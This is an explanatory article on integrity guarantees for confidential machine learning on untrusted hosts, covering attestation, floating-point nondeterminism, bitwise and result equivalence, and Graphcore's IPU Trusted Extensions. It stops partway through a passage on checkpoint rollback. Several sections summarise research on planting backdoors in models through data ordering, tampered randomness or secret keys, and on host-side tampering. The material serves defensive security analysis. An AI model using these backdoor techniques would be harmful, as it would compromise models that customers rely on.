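# Bitwise and result equivalence: what integrity means for confidential machine learning on untrusted hardware

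## Running a model on a machine someone else controls

Confidential machine learning means training or running a machine-learning model on a computer whose owner should not be able to read or change the work. Large models run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The best known is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Many organisations rent accelerators from a cloud provider, and they need this protection because whoever operates a rented machine can ordinarily read and alter its memory.

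Much of the writing on this subject concerns secrecy, but a customer also has to know that the machine did the work as ordered. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) sets a strict standard for this. A trained model should match, bit for bit, the one that training would have produced with no attacker present, and a finished model should give the same results as it would with no attacker. Whether anyone can meet that standard, and check that it has been met, depends on what hardware can prove about the software it runs and on how computers round numbers.

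### The parties and what they stand to lose

A hospital with labelled X-ray images and a developer who has written a training program might want to train a diagnostic model together on a cloud server. Neither trusts the company that operates the server, and they trust each other only partly. The hospital does not want the developer to see its patients' images, and the developer does not want the hospital to copy its program.

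*Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 140 works in this area and divides the participants into data owners, model owners and platform owners, whose interests often conflict. One organisation can hold two of these roles. For instance, if a security policy forbids medical data from leaving a hospital, the model has to run on the hospital's own machines. The hospital then owns both the data and the platform, and the model's developer is the party at risk from the platform.

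A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. A batch is a group of inputs that the machine processes together. In a training step, the program runs one batch through the model, calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error, and changes them. A seed is the starting number of a random-number generator, and it determines choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights and other training state, saved partway through training so that training can resume from it. An inference request is one input that a user sends to a trained model for an answer. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator.

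The hospital and the developer want confidentiality and integrity against a hostile operator. Confidentiality means that the operator cannot learn the images, the program or the weights. Integrity means that the operator cannot change the data, the program or the outcome without being noticed. An operator would violate integrity by skipping half the training steps to save electricity, or by answering the hospital's later inference requests with a cheaper model. Availability means that the work gets done at all.

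A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it, hides the images from the operator. But the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, points out that such encryption cannot by itself ensure that the operator performed the right operations. Conversely, a machine may run the right program and still leak secrets through a side channel, an indirect sign of its activity such as power use or timing. In the consortium's example, a cryptographic routine performs an extra addition for every 1 in the binary form of a secret number, so anyone who can measure the processor's power use closely enough can work out the number without altering the computation.

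Confidential machine learning does not guarantee availability, because the operator can always switch the server off. The consortium and Vaswani and colleagues both put such attacks out of scope. The hospital can at least see the damage, because it ends up with no model, whereas a successful attack on integrity would leave it with a wrong model that looks right.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

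A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that hardware isolates so that privileged software outside it cannot read or change its code or data. On an ordinary server, that software includes the operating system and the hypervisor (the program that divides one machine among several customers), and both can read the customers' memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity.

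In processors, TEEs rely largely on encrypted memory. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload, computes on the plain data inside the TEE, and encrypts the result before writing it back. An operator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Some TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, enclose part of a single application. Others, such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, enclose a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so existing programs can run in them unchanged.

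The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold. "Trusted" here means that the customer depends on a component, whether or not it deserves that trust. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the hardware, the host's operating system, the hypervisor and everything the customer runs on top. A TEE removes the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the boot firmware from the TCB, but the processor, its firmware and all the software inside the TEE remain. A TEE therefore does not correct bugs in the developer's training program. ANSSI notes that cloud providers often place their own code inside the customer's virtual machine, such as the firmware that starts it, which puts the provider's code back in the TCB.

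Before the hospital can rely on a TEE on a distant server, it must know that the TEE is real and what is running in it. It learns this through attestation, a signed report from the hardware to a remote party on the code and configuration it is running. The main item in the report is a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code or configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The report also gives the processor model, firmware version and security settings. The hardware signs the report with a key that never leaves it, and the manufacturer certifies that key.

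Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, give the participants standard names. The attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the verdict. The release of health records and the release of a key that decrypts a model are among their examples of such action. If the hospital does its own verifying, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

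1. The hospital opens a connection to the server and sends a challenge, a value that it has not used before.
2. The server's software, which nobody trusts, passes the challenge to the trusted hardware. The hardware collects its measurements and signs them together with the challenge.
3. The hospital checks the signature and follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's public key.
4. It compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that the approved program and settings should produce, and confirms that the report contains its own challenge.
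5. Only then does it release the key that decrypts the images, over a channel secured by a key that the report itself contains.

The developer goes through the same exchange before releasing the keys to its own secrets. It withholds the keys until then because the initial program enters the TEE unencrypted, so the operator could read any key included in it. The challenge prevents the operator from presenting an old report. The measurement is also necessary because a valid signature alone shows only that a genuine TEE exists somewhere, and that TEE could be running a program that sends the images to the operator.

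A report describes the attester at one moment, so it may not cover code that the TEE loads after the hardware has taken its first measurement. The usual remedy is a chain in which each piece of software checks the next before starting it. When ANSSI reviewed cloud offerings for confidential virtual machines in October 2025, it found none that let a customer audit the whole chain. Flaws also turn up in the TCB itself. Manufacturers can fix many of them with new firmware, and a relying party can reject machines that lack the fix by requiring a recent version number in the report.

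"Untrusted hardware" is a loose term that usually means an untrusted host around an accelerator chip that the customers trust. The host includes the server, operating system and operator, and the customers assume the attacker controls all of it. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who controls all the host's software and has physical access to the machine but cannot get inside the chip package.

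Organisations disagree about how much to trust such chips. The Confidential Computing Consortium says confidential computing should address simple physical attacks, such as listening in on the wires between processor and memory, but not long, invasive attacks on the chip. ANSSI is more critical. It notes that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets and that attackers have regularly bypassed these protections over the past ten years. It still recommends the technology as an extra layer of defence, but not as a reason to use a provider that the customer considers potentially hostile. On that advice, the hospital should find another provider or buy its own machines.

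Other schemes do not trust any of the provider's hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers a provider who claims that a certain computation on a certain input gave a certain output. An outside verifier later picks some of these claims to check. The verifier can run the computation again on its own hardware, which is called recomputation, or the provider can give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the computation was done correctly and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Recomputation relies on comparing the provider's numbers with the verifier's, but two machines that both run the computation correctly can produce different numbers.

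### Why equal inputs can give unequal bits

Attestation does not remove this difficulty, because a measurement identifies the program, and one program can produce different bits from the same input. The cause is floating-point arithmetic, which works on numbers stored with a fixed number of significant digits and a movable point.

The common 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 significant binary digits. That is enough to represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, which is 2 to the power of 24. Just above that value the format can represent only even numbers. Now add 1 to 16,777,216. The exact answer, 16,777,217, has no representation, and it lies exactly halfway between two numbers that do. The standard rule breaks such a tie in favour of the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 16,777,216. Adding another 1 has the same effect, so:

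(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the second line, the two small numbers first combine into a 2, which is large enough not to be lost to rounding. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is non-associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms can change the total. A machine that produces either answer above has followed the rules exactly.

Machine learning consists largely of sums. Every entry in a matrix product is a sum that can have thousands of terms, and the order in which a kernel adds them, called the reduction order, affects the rounded result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article about large language models (LLMs) from the AI company Thinking Machines, demonstrates this with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them up after each of 10,000 shuffles produced 102 different totals, all very close to zero.

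Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, did the same with long lists in the more precise 64-bit format. Reordering a million numbers shifted the total by as much as 4.3 × 10⁻¹³, which is more than the 10⁻¹⁴ error that some correctness tests in scientific software allow. Neural networks can magnify such differences because they pass their sums through non-linear functions. Training can magnify them further because it feeds the result of each step into the next, but inference does not involve these training steps.

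A reduction order might change for two reasons. One is atomic addition, a GPU operation in which parallel threads add to one memory location in whatever order they arrive. If 100 cores each add a number to a shared total, the hardware guarantees that every number is counted, but the order depends on which core finishes first, and that can vary from run to run. This is true nondeterminism, because the same program may give different bits when run twice on the same machine with the same input.

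Programmers can often avoid it with little loss of speed by having the cores add numbers in fixed pairs, then add the pair totals in fixed pairs, and so on up a tree. In timings by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, a sum built entirely from atomic additions was about a hundred times slower than the fastest alternatives. According to Thinking Machines, LLMs usually use no atomic additions when answering a request, though Cankaya found exceptions in some kernels that unpack compressed weights. Training is more likely to be affected because some widely used kernels for computing weight updates still use atomic additions.

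The other reason is that even a deterministic computation can give different bits when the conditions change. A computation is deterministic if repeating it under the same conditions always gives identical bits, as most GPU kernels for LLM inference do. Software libraries choose a kernel to suit the shape of the matrices, so a different batch size can change the reduction order. A newer version of a library may also choose a different kernel. Results can also differ between GPU models, because each generation's matrix circuits add terms in their own fixed order, and some GPUs have their own way of approximating functions such as exponentials.

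Thinking Machines tested matrix multiplication on a GPU. Repeating one multiplication 1,000 times gave identical bits every time. The second test multiplied the first row of a matrix alone, then again along with the other 2,047 rows. The results for that row differed by as much as 1,669.25, in sums whose individual terms reach a million. A computation that passed this second test would be batch-invariant, meaning it would give identical bits for a request however many other requests the machine processed with it.

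The hospital sees none of this from outside. If it sends the same image twice, the server may be busy the first time and idle the second, and the two answers may differ in their last digits even though every kernel is deterministic. With deterministic kernels, a verifier who knows the batch size, the GPU model and the software versions can recreate the same conditions and expect the same bits. If a kernel uses atomic additions, matching those settings is not enough, because they do not fix the order in which the additions arrive. If the hospital repeats a request on a different GPU of its own and gets different bits, that alone is not evidence of tampering.

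## What the two goals say

Vaswani and colleagues define integrity in their threat model, which sets out what an attacker can do and what the system should guarantee anyway. For training, integrity means that the final model is "bitwise equivalent" to the one the same job would have produced with no attacker. For inference, it means that each request gets the result it would have got with no attacker. The inference goal has no established name, but "result equivalence" is a convenient one.

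Both goals compare the actual run with a reference run, which is an imagined run of the same job with no attacker. Vaswani and colleagues trust the training script, its settings and the compiler, which translates the script into instructions for the chip. They also trust each party for the data it provides. If any of these contains a mistake, the reference run contains it too. When the parties do not trust one another, Vaswani and colleagues suggest that they all review the script, compile it on their own machines and confirm they get identical files. The hospital and the developer would then agree on the reference run before training starts.

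### The right output or none

The 2022 paper also puts liveness properties out of scope. These are guarantees that something will eventually happen, such as progress and availability. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) repeat the two definitions almost word for word in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* but leave out this exclusion. Their position does not seem to have changed, because they still accept that a misbehaving host can cause a denial of service. The customer may therefore receive no output, but any output they do receive is guaranteed to be right.

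To write both goals as conditions, let W_ref be the weights from the reference run, and let W_A be the weights the customer receives when an attacker A controls the host. For a request x, let y_ref(x) and y_A(x) be the corresponding answers.

- **Bitwise equivalence:** for every attacker A, if training ends and the customer accepts the model, then W_A = W_ref.
- **Result equivalence:** for every attacker A and every request x, if the customer accepts the answer, then y_A(x) = y_ref(x).

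"Every attacker" means every attacker that the threat model allows. The word "accepts" does not appear in the original definitions, but the conditions need it because a host can always send back a file of random numbers, and the customer must have some way to reject it. The survey *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) gives an example from inference. A TEE may compute the right prediction, but an attacker on the server may then replace it on its way out, which the recipient would find hard to notice. If the TEE signs its predictions, the recipient can reject the fake.

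A check that rejected everything would satisfy both conditions but be useless, so the customer also needs the check to accept the output when there is no attacker. In the theory of proof systems, this property is called completeness, and the property of not accepting wrong outputs is called soundness.

Result equivalence applies to each request separately, so it does not protect a set of answers as a whole. Suppose the hospital sends 1,000 images and receives 950 answers. All 950 may be right, but the host may have influenced which 50 are missing. If it could recognise urgent cases by the time of day they arrive, it could drop those, and the hospital would underestimate how common urgent cases are.

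Cryptographers define security by a similar comparison between a real and an ideal execution. In the ideal execution, everyone gives their inputs to an incorruptible party, which does the computation and returns the outputs. In the real execution, a protocol replaces that party. The protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing in the real execution that it couldn't also achieve in the ideal one. The description of the ideal party therefore also determines which attacks remain possible. For example, it specifies whether an attacker can abort the protocol, according to *MPC Study Group*, a set of study notes on the method. "The right output or none" corresponds to an ideal party that lets the attacker block an output but not change it.

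The cryptographic comparison is broader than the two goals because it covers what the attacker learns as well as what the customer receives. Vaswani and colleagues treat confidentiality as a separate guarantee. Protocols use random numbers, so cryptographers compare the probabilities of the possible outcomes in the two executions. They usually tolerate a negligible difference, such as the chance that an attacker guesses a key.

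### When honest runs differ

The equation W_A = W_ref makes sense only if the reference run has a single outcome. Suppose a training program uses atomic additions, so that two runs end in different weights without any interference. An honest run could then fail the test because its weights differ from those of another honest run. Changing the seed has a larger effect than a change in rounding.

Vaswani and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The compiler for their chip schedules all the work in advance, which may be why they assumed a single outcome. For other systems, there are three ways to repair the goal, each leaving the attacker a different amount of freedom.

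**Any possible outcome.** The most lenient repair is to accept any model that an honest run could have produced. If H is the set of these models, the condition becomes W_A ∈ H. In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) use a condition of this form for processor TEEs, which they call enclaves. They require every execution of a program on the remote machine to be one of the program's expected executions, including ones that end early, because the attacker can stop the program at any time. The paper gives machine-checked proofs that formal models of Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor meet this requirement against an attacker who controls the operating system and the hypervisor.

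This condition is weak because it lets the attacker choose which of the possible outcomes occurs, and machine learning can have a great many. Vaswani and colleagues tested their system on a dataset with 50,000 training images, and the number of ways to order them has more than 213,000 digits. An honest shuffle could produce any of these orders, so an attacker who chose one would still meet the condition. Subramanyan and colleagues' definition has the same gap. Its expected executions include one for every possible sequence of inputs, which include whatever the program reads from memory that the attacker controls. An execution on rearranged images therefore counts as expected unless the training program itself checks that the images arrive complete and in the right order.

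**The same distribution.** A stricter repair is to require that the attacker does not change the odds. Each possible model w should come out as often as it would without an attacker:

P(W_A = w) = P(W_ref = w)

A host that favours certain outcomes would violate this condition. The hospital cannot check the condition from the one model it receives, because any model that a fair draw could produce could also come from a biased one. It has to trust the process that made the random choices.

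The attacker's power to stop a run makes this harder. If honest training has two equally likely outcomes and the host can tell which one is coming, it can let the run finish when it wants that outcome, and otherwise switch the machine off and start again. Every run follows the program exactly, but the hospital always ends up with the outcome the host prefers. Encryption helps by hiding the weights from the host, though side channels might still reveal something. Subramanyan and colleagues note that an attacker can run an enclave as many times as it wishes, and that the user can defend against this by refusing to give secrets to other copies. The hospital could likewise release its keys for only one run, but it would then have to approve every restart after an ordinary crash.

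**Fixed choices.** The third repair is to treat everything that could vary between honest runs as part of the input. Let r stand for the seed, the data order and the reduction order. Once r is fixed, the reference run has one outcome, and the condition is an equation again:

W_A(r) = W_ref(r)

Subramanyan and colleagues' formal model similarly counts the random numbers a program receives among its inputs, so a given sequence of inputs allows exactly one execution. But the model also assumes the program runs in a single thread and has no other source of nondeterminism. A GPU running thousands of threads with atomic additions does not fit this assumption. A customer can write the seed and the data order in a file, but the kernels and the hardware have to enforce the reduction order.

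This is the only one of the three conditions that lets a customer check a run by comparing two files. Who chooses r still matters, because the comparison won't detect a host that chooses a seed to suit itself and then reports it truthfully. A second run with that seed gives the same weights.

The same problem arises at inference when a language model generates text. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An honest service can therefore give differently worded answers to the same prompt. Suppose the hospital uses a language model to draft reports, and after the opening words "The scan shows" the model gives "no" a probability of 97% and "a" a probability of 3%. An honest service would then pick "a" in about 3 of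 every 100 drafts that open with those words.

If the hospital accepts any possible outcome, the host may choose "a" every time. The usual formula gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the program excludes unlikely tokens, the host could send almost any text. Requiring the same distribution would rule this out. The hospital could detect a strong bias by sending the same prompt many times, but not from a single answer. With fixed choices, the customer and the provider agree on a sampling seed. The prompt, weights and seed then determine the text, as long as the rounding stays the same.

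Rounding can change the output even if the program always takes the most likely token. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. Other users' requests in the same batch can cause such a rounding difference.

### Bits for training, results for inference

Vaswani and colleagues do not explain why they ask for equal bits from training and equal results from inference, so any explanation is an interpretation. The difference in wording may not matter. If a chip always computes the same bits from the same input, equal results are equal bits. In the 2022 paper, they also focus on training and leave software support for inference to future work, so they had less reason to define an inference result precisely.

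If the wording is deliberate, the reason may be that people use the two outputs differently. The hospital acts on an answer, such as the label "pneumonia". If one machine scores an image 0.8134521 for pneumonia and another scores it 0.8134519, both report the same label and the difference doesn't affect the hospital. A model's weights are a long list of numbers with no such obvious reading, and the hospital may later train them further or apply them to images unlike any in its tests. It is hard to say in advance how much two sets of weights can differ and still count as the same model.

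Equal bits also let the parties compare hashes of the weights without showing each other the weights. An inference service can then include the same hash in its attestation report, which ties its answers to the exact model that came out of training.

The word "results" could refer to labels, the scores behind them or whole texts. A customer who compares only labels will miss differences in the scores. Customers and providers therefore have to agree on what counts as a result before anyone can say whether two results are equal.

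Bitwise equivalence leaves no such choice, but any difference violates it, however small the effect. Flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 stored in FP32 changes it to about 0.50000006, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent instead changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably ruin the model. Hardware faults can also flip bits, so unequal bits do not prove an attack.

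### Whether equal accuracy would be enough

Vaswani and colleagues trained the same models with and without their protections and reported the same prediction accuracy, but they did not report that the weights were identical. Accuracy is the share of test examples that a model gets right, and the hospital can measure it on images held back from training. Equal accuracy would be much easier to check than bitwise equivalence, since rounding differences would rarely matter, but an attacker can do harm that an accuracy test does not reveal.

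*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who controls the order of the training examples but does not change them. The usual training method assumes that the order is random, but according to the paper, people rarely test or enforce this in practice. In experiments on image and text datasets, the effect on accuracy ranged from none to leaving the model no better than guessing. The researchers also planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger.

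The hospital would notice a model that only guesses, but a backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary test images are unlikely to contain the trigger. These attacks matter especially on an untrusted host, since the host's operating system and storage deliver the data. In some variants every example still appears exactly once, so an honest shuffle could have produced the same order. A customer who accepted any outcome an honest shuffle could produce would have no grounds to object to the resulting model. Fixing the data order in advance would rule out the attack.

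*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical argument against relying on accuracy. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can add such a backdoor to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree, so an accuracy test cannot tell them apart. Comparing the model's bits with those from the reference run would reveal the change, because the altered model is a different file.

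For two simpler kinds of model, the trainer can plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers, while using the prescribed algorithm and data. Even someone who has the weights, the training data and those random numbers cannot feasibly distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

This result matters for two of the repairs. Requiring the same distribution would not be enough if the customer only tested whether models looked as they should, since the backdoored model passes every feasible test of that kind. It differs from an honestly trained model because the trainer holds a key that works on it. The cryptographic comparison of real and ideal executions accounts for this key because it includes what the attacker knows. Fixed choices would not be enough either if the trainer could set them, since an auditor who repeated the training with the trainer's random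 numbers would get the same backdoored weights, bit for bit.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a system for verifying training must also control where the randomness comes from. They say the customer can supply the random numbers as part of the input, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together using a protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest. The hospital's simplest option would be to choose the seed, alone or with the developer, and send it with the encrypted data.

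The proofs of the randomness-only result cover only a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods. Large modern networks are far more complicated, so the result does not prove that a bad seed alone can plant a backdoor in one of them. Neither paper shows an attacker steering a model through the reduction order, which changes only the rounding. For security, fixing the seed and the data order is probably more important than fixing the reduction order, which matters mainly because the bits will not match unless it is fixed.

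Cleaning the model afterwards is not a reliable substitute for the comparison. Goldwasser and colleagues considered two ways to do it. The first is to train the model a little further, but they show that some of their backdoors survive this. The second is to add random noise to each input, which works only if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be. An attacker who knows what noise to expect can prepare for it.

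Mo and colleagues observe that nobody can tell whether a given weight is uncompromised just by inspecting it; training has to be re-run under the same settings. They explain that there is no comprehensive theory of what happens inside training, so a weight's correct value can only be found by computing it. They add that an attacker on integrity may need to change only one step, or even one bit. These observations support bitwise equivalence as a goal, but they also mean that someone who does not trust the original machine may have to repeat the computation.

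### Faithful training on bad data

Equality with the reference run means only that the attacker changed nothing, so a model can pass the test and still be bad. If the hospital has labelled some cases of pneumonia as healthy, the reference run uses those labels too, and a model faithfully trained on them matches it bit for bit. The same is true of a bug in the developer's script. Mo and colleagues note more generally that protecting training and inference leaves data preparation exposed. A sensor can sign its readings to show that nobody altered them later, but people usually add the labels, and a signature does not show that a label is correct.

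The labels may also be wrong on purpose. Vaswani and colleagues trust each party with the integrity of its own data, so their guarantee protects the developer against the cloud operator but not against a dishonest hospital. If several hospitals contributed images, one could plant a backdoor through its own images, and the result would still match the reference run's.

At inference, the reference run takes both the weights and the input as given. A service that faithfully runs a backdoored model therefore meets the goal of result equivalence, even when someone uses the trigger. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make the model give a wrong answer, raise a related issue. Mo and colleagues count them as attacks on the integrity of inference. Under the definition that Vaswani and colleagues use, an input altered before it enters the protected system does not violate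 integrity, because the reference run would receive the same altered input and give the same wrong answer. "Integrity" therefore means different things in the two papers, and a provider could truthfully claim it in the narrower sense while customers understood the broader one.

The comparison is also of little use when the provider designs the training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verified training suits a customer who is buying only computing power and already knows which algorithm to run. Many customers hire a provider for its expertise as well, and leave the choice of algorithm to it. A bank in that position can check that the provider ran the program it said it would run, but has no independent reference run to show what a trustworthy program would have produced.

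## Graphcore's trusted accelerator

Vaswani and colleagues built IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX) to meet their own training goal. ITX is a set of additions to the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. With ITX, the hospital and the developer could train their model on a server without trusting any part of the host, not even a TEE in its main processor.

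ITX is designed to block every way the host could make the actual run depart from the reference run, rather than to compare the finished weights of the two runs. If it succeeds, and if the chip always computes the same bits from the same inputs, the weights must match.

### The chip and the additions

Vaswani and colleagues describe the GC200 model of the IPU as having 1,472 tiles. Each tile is a processor core with its own small memory, and together these memories hold about 900 MB. In each round of work, the tiles wait until all of them are ready, exchange data, and then compute separately. New data comes from a buffer in the server's memory over PCIe, the connection between a server and its add-on cards.

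This layout suits a secure design because the tiles compute only on data that is already inside the chip. Someone who taps the server's wiring cannot see or alter a calculation in progress. A job also occupies the whole chip, so no other customer can run a program beside it to spy on it.

ITX adds a separate microcontroller, the Confidential Compute Unit (CCU), to the board. The CCU gives the board its identity, signs attestation reports and handles keys. ITX also adds encryption engines between the tiles and the host, and a "trusted mode" that cuts the host off from the chip's memory and settings. The additions to the chip itself take up less than 1% of its area.

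### One job from start to finish

On an offline machine, the developer compiles the training script into a job manifest and binaries, which are the files of instructions for the tiles. The manifest lists a hash of each IPU's binary, the points at which the chip has to synchronise with the host, and the encryption keys that the CCU should load at each point. The developer encrypts the binaries, the initial weights and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The hospital encrypts its images and labels on its own machine. Both upload the encrypted files and keep the keys.

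If the hospital does not trust the developer, it has to review the script, compile it itself, and check that the binary's hash matches the one in the manifest. This works only if the compiler always produces identical files from the same script. The hospital also has to read the program, which the developer wanted to keep secret. The developer can still hide the initial weights and the learning rate, since these are separate encrypted inputs. To hide the program as well, the hospital and the developer would need an auditor they both trust.

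Anyone can then start the job. When the host's software requests a TEE, the CCU lets outstanding transfers finish, switches the chip into trusted mode, wipes the tiles' memory and measures the chip's settings. It signs an attestation report that covers these settings, the manifest and the bootloader, which is the small program that will load the binary. The report also identifies the parties and specifies who supplies each input and who may receive the trained model.

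The hospital and the developer check the report, which includes a public key that the CCU generated for this run alone. Each party encrypts its data keys with this public key so that only this CCU can read them. The encryption also depends on the manifest, so the CCU could not recover the keys if the host had started a different job. Once the host has passed the encrypted keys to the CCU, the hospital and the developer can go offline.

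Next, the CCU puts the bootloader on every tile. Each tile fetches its part of the binary from the server's memory in encrypted blocks of up to 1 KB, and the engines decrypt each block as it enters the chip. The tiles then hash the whole binary, and the CCU stops the job if the hash differs from the one in the manifest. During training, the tiles fetch images and labels in the same kind of block.

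Finally, the chip encrypts the trained weights and writes them to the server's memory. The key depends on random numbers that all the parties contributed for this run. If the host delivers a forged file or a model from an earlier run, the integrity check will fail when the hospital tries to decrypt it. The hospital can therefore reject a wrong output, as bitwise equivalence requires.

All of this relies on the CCU being genuine. When the CCU first starts up, it generates a secret that never leaves it, so not even Graphcore learns it. It derives its signing keys from this secret and from hashes of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different signing key. Vaswani and colleagues assume that attackers may control the factory and could fit boards with CCUs that contain malicious firmware. They propose that Graphcore put a secret into the firmware of each batch and certify only the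 boards that prove they have it.

### What stops the host from changing the result

The host stores all the encrypted files and carries every block to the chip, so it has many opportunities to interfere. The design has an answer to each of the following:

| What the host might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Altering an image, a label or an instruction on its way to the chip | The altered block fails its integrity check |
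| Repeating blocks, reordering them or mixing up streams | The tile checks each block's position and stream |
| Writing to the chip's memory or changing its settings | Trusted mode blocks the access |
| Loading a different program | The hash of the binary does not match the manifest |
| Skipping or rearranging steps of the training program | The binary fixes the whole schedule |
| Asking the CCU for the wrong keys at the wrong time | Decryption fails |

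Most of these attacks only end the job, which the host could do anyway.

ITX uses authenticated encryption, which hides data and detects changes to it. Each block, or frame, consists of a 128-bit initialisation vector (IV), the encrypted content and a 128-bit tag. The IV must be different for every frame encrypted with the same key. The tag is a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. If the host changes even one bit of the frame, the tag no longer matches the rest of the frame.

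The tag alone would not stop the host from swapping two frames. If the host delivered frame 8 of the hospital's images before frame 7, both would pass the tag check because both are genuine. ITX therefore builds each IV from the stream's type, the stream's number and the frame's position in the stream. The program on the tile works out which IV should come next and raises a security exception if it receives a different one. The host cannot relabel frame 8 as frame 7, because the tag also covers the IV. If the host withholds frame 7, the tile waits for it.

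This check stops a malicious host from using the attacks that Shumailov and colleagues carried out by reordering training data, but the hospital still decides the order in which it encrypts its own images. The compiler must ensure that no IV repeats under the same key, because with this type of encryption a repeated IV would severely compromise both secrecy and integrity.

Encryption protects the data that enters the chip but does not determine what the chip does with it. Vaswani and colleagues compare their design with GuardNN, an earlier accelerator that also encrypts inputs and outputs and tries to remove the host's processor from the TCB. In GuardNN, an attacker who controls that processor can still tamper with the instruction schedule. The attacker might, for instance, skip some training steps without touching any encrypted data.

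The IPU's compiler assigns each operation to a tile, reserves the memory and schedules the data exchanges in advance, and all of this becomes part of the binary. The host supplies data when the tiles request it but does not control what they compute. On a GPU, the host's software directs the work, so customers have to trust some of that software.

The fixed schedule probably keeps the rounding the same as well. The compiler decides which IPU tile adds which numbers and when, so tiles do not add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The tiles wait for data from the host before they compute, so its arrival time should not affect the order of the additions. Vaswani and colleagues do not explicitly claim that the IPU is deterministic, but its design suggests that it is, provided the program uses no random numbers.

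### Rounding at random

The IPU's hardware for rounding numbers at random is an easily overlooked source of randomness. Graphcore describes it in *Half-precision floating point and stochastic rounding*, a chapter of its software documentation.

Half precision is a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Ordinary rounding turns 2,048.5 back into 2,048, so a program could add 0.5 to 2,048 a thousand times without any effect. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighbouring numbers at random, favouring the nearer one. It rounds 2,048.5 to 2,048 with 75% probability and to 2,050 with 25%. The results are right on average, so a thousand additions bring the total to about 2,548. This is useful in training because many of the changes to the weights are very small.

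The drawback of stochastic rounding is that two honest runs with different random numbers end in different bits. According to the documentation, stochastic rounding shares a seed with the random-number functions of TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework. Each IPU has its own seed, which the software sets randomly by default. To repeat the same random numbers, a developer can reset the seed, but must also set the "deterministicWorkers" option to "portable" because of the chip's hardware threads. Otherwise, an operation would presumably draw a different random number if a different thread carried it out.

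A developer may not know that stochastic rounding is on. Graphcore's *API changes*, a list of changes between software versions, warns that in the older configuration system, just calling the function for floating-point settings turned it on.

With stochastic rounding and the default seed, the reference run can produce different results each time. The hospital and the developer would have to turn the feature off or agree on a seed. Vaswani and colleagues do not mention stochastic rounding or explain where a seed would come from in trusted mode. The seed should go in the binary or in one of the encrypted inputs, so that the host cannot choose it.

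### Restarting from an old checkpoint

In ITX, the IPU saves checkpoints at regular intervals, containing the weights and the offsets, which record how far the program has read into each data stream. The chip encrypts checkpoints in frames like those for the training data. Each frame's IV includes the checkpoint number and identifies the tile that saved the frame, so the host cannot alter a checkpoint or give one tile's part to another.

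The host cannot resume a job on its own either. The new attestation report includes the checkpoint's number, and the parties have to send the CCU the random numbers they contributed to the previous run, because the CCU cannot derive the checkpoint's key without them.

But the parties do not learn whether the checkpoint is the most recent one. Suppose the host has checkpoints 1 to 9 and claims that the last one is number 3. The report correctly lists number 3, so the hospital has no reason to object. Vaswani and colleagues leave this problem out of scope because solving it would require some form of trusted permanent storage.

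Going back to an old checkpoint does not necessarily change the final weights. Let s_t stand for everything in the chip that can affect training after step t, and let b_t be the batch used in step t. If every step is deterministic, some fixed function F describes it:

s_(t+1) = F(s_t, b_(t+1))

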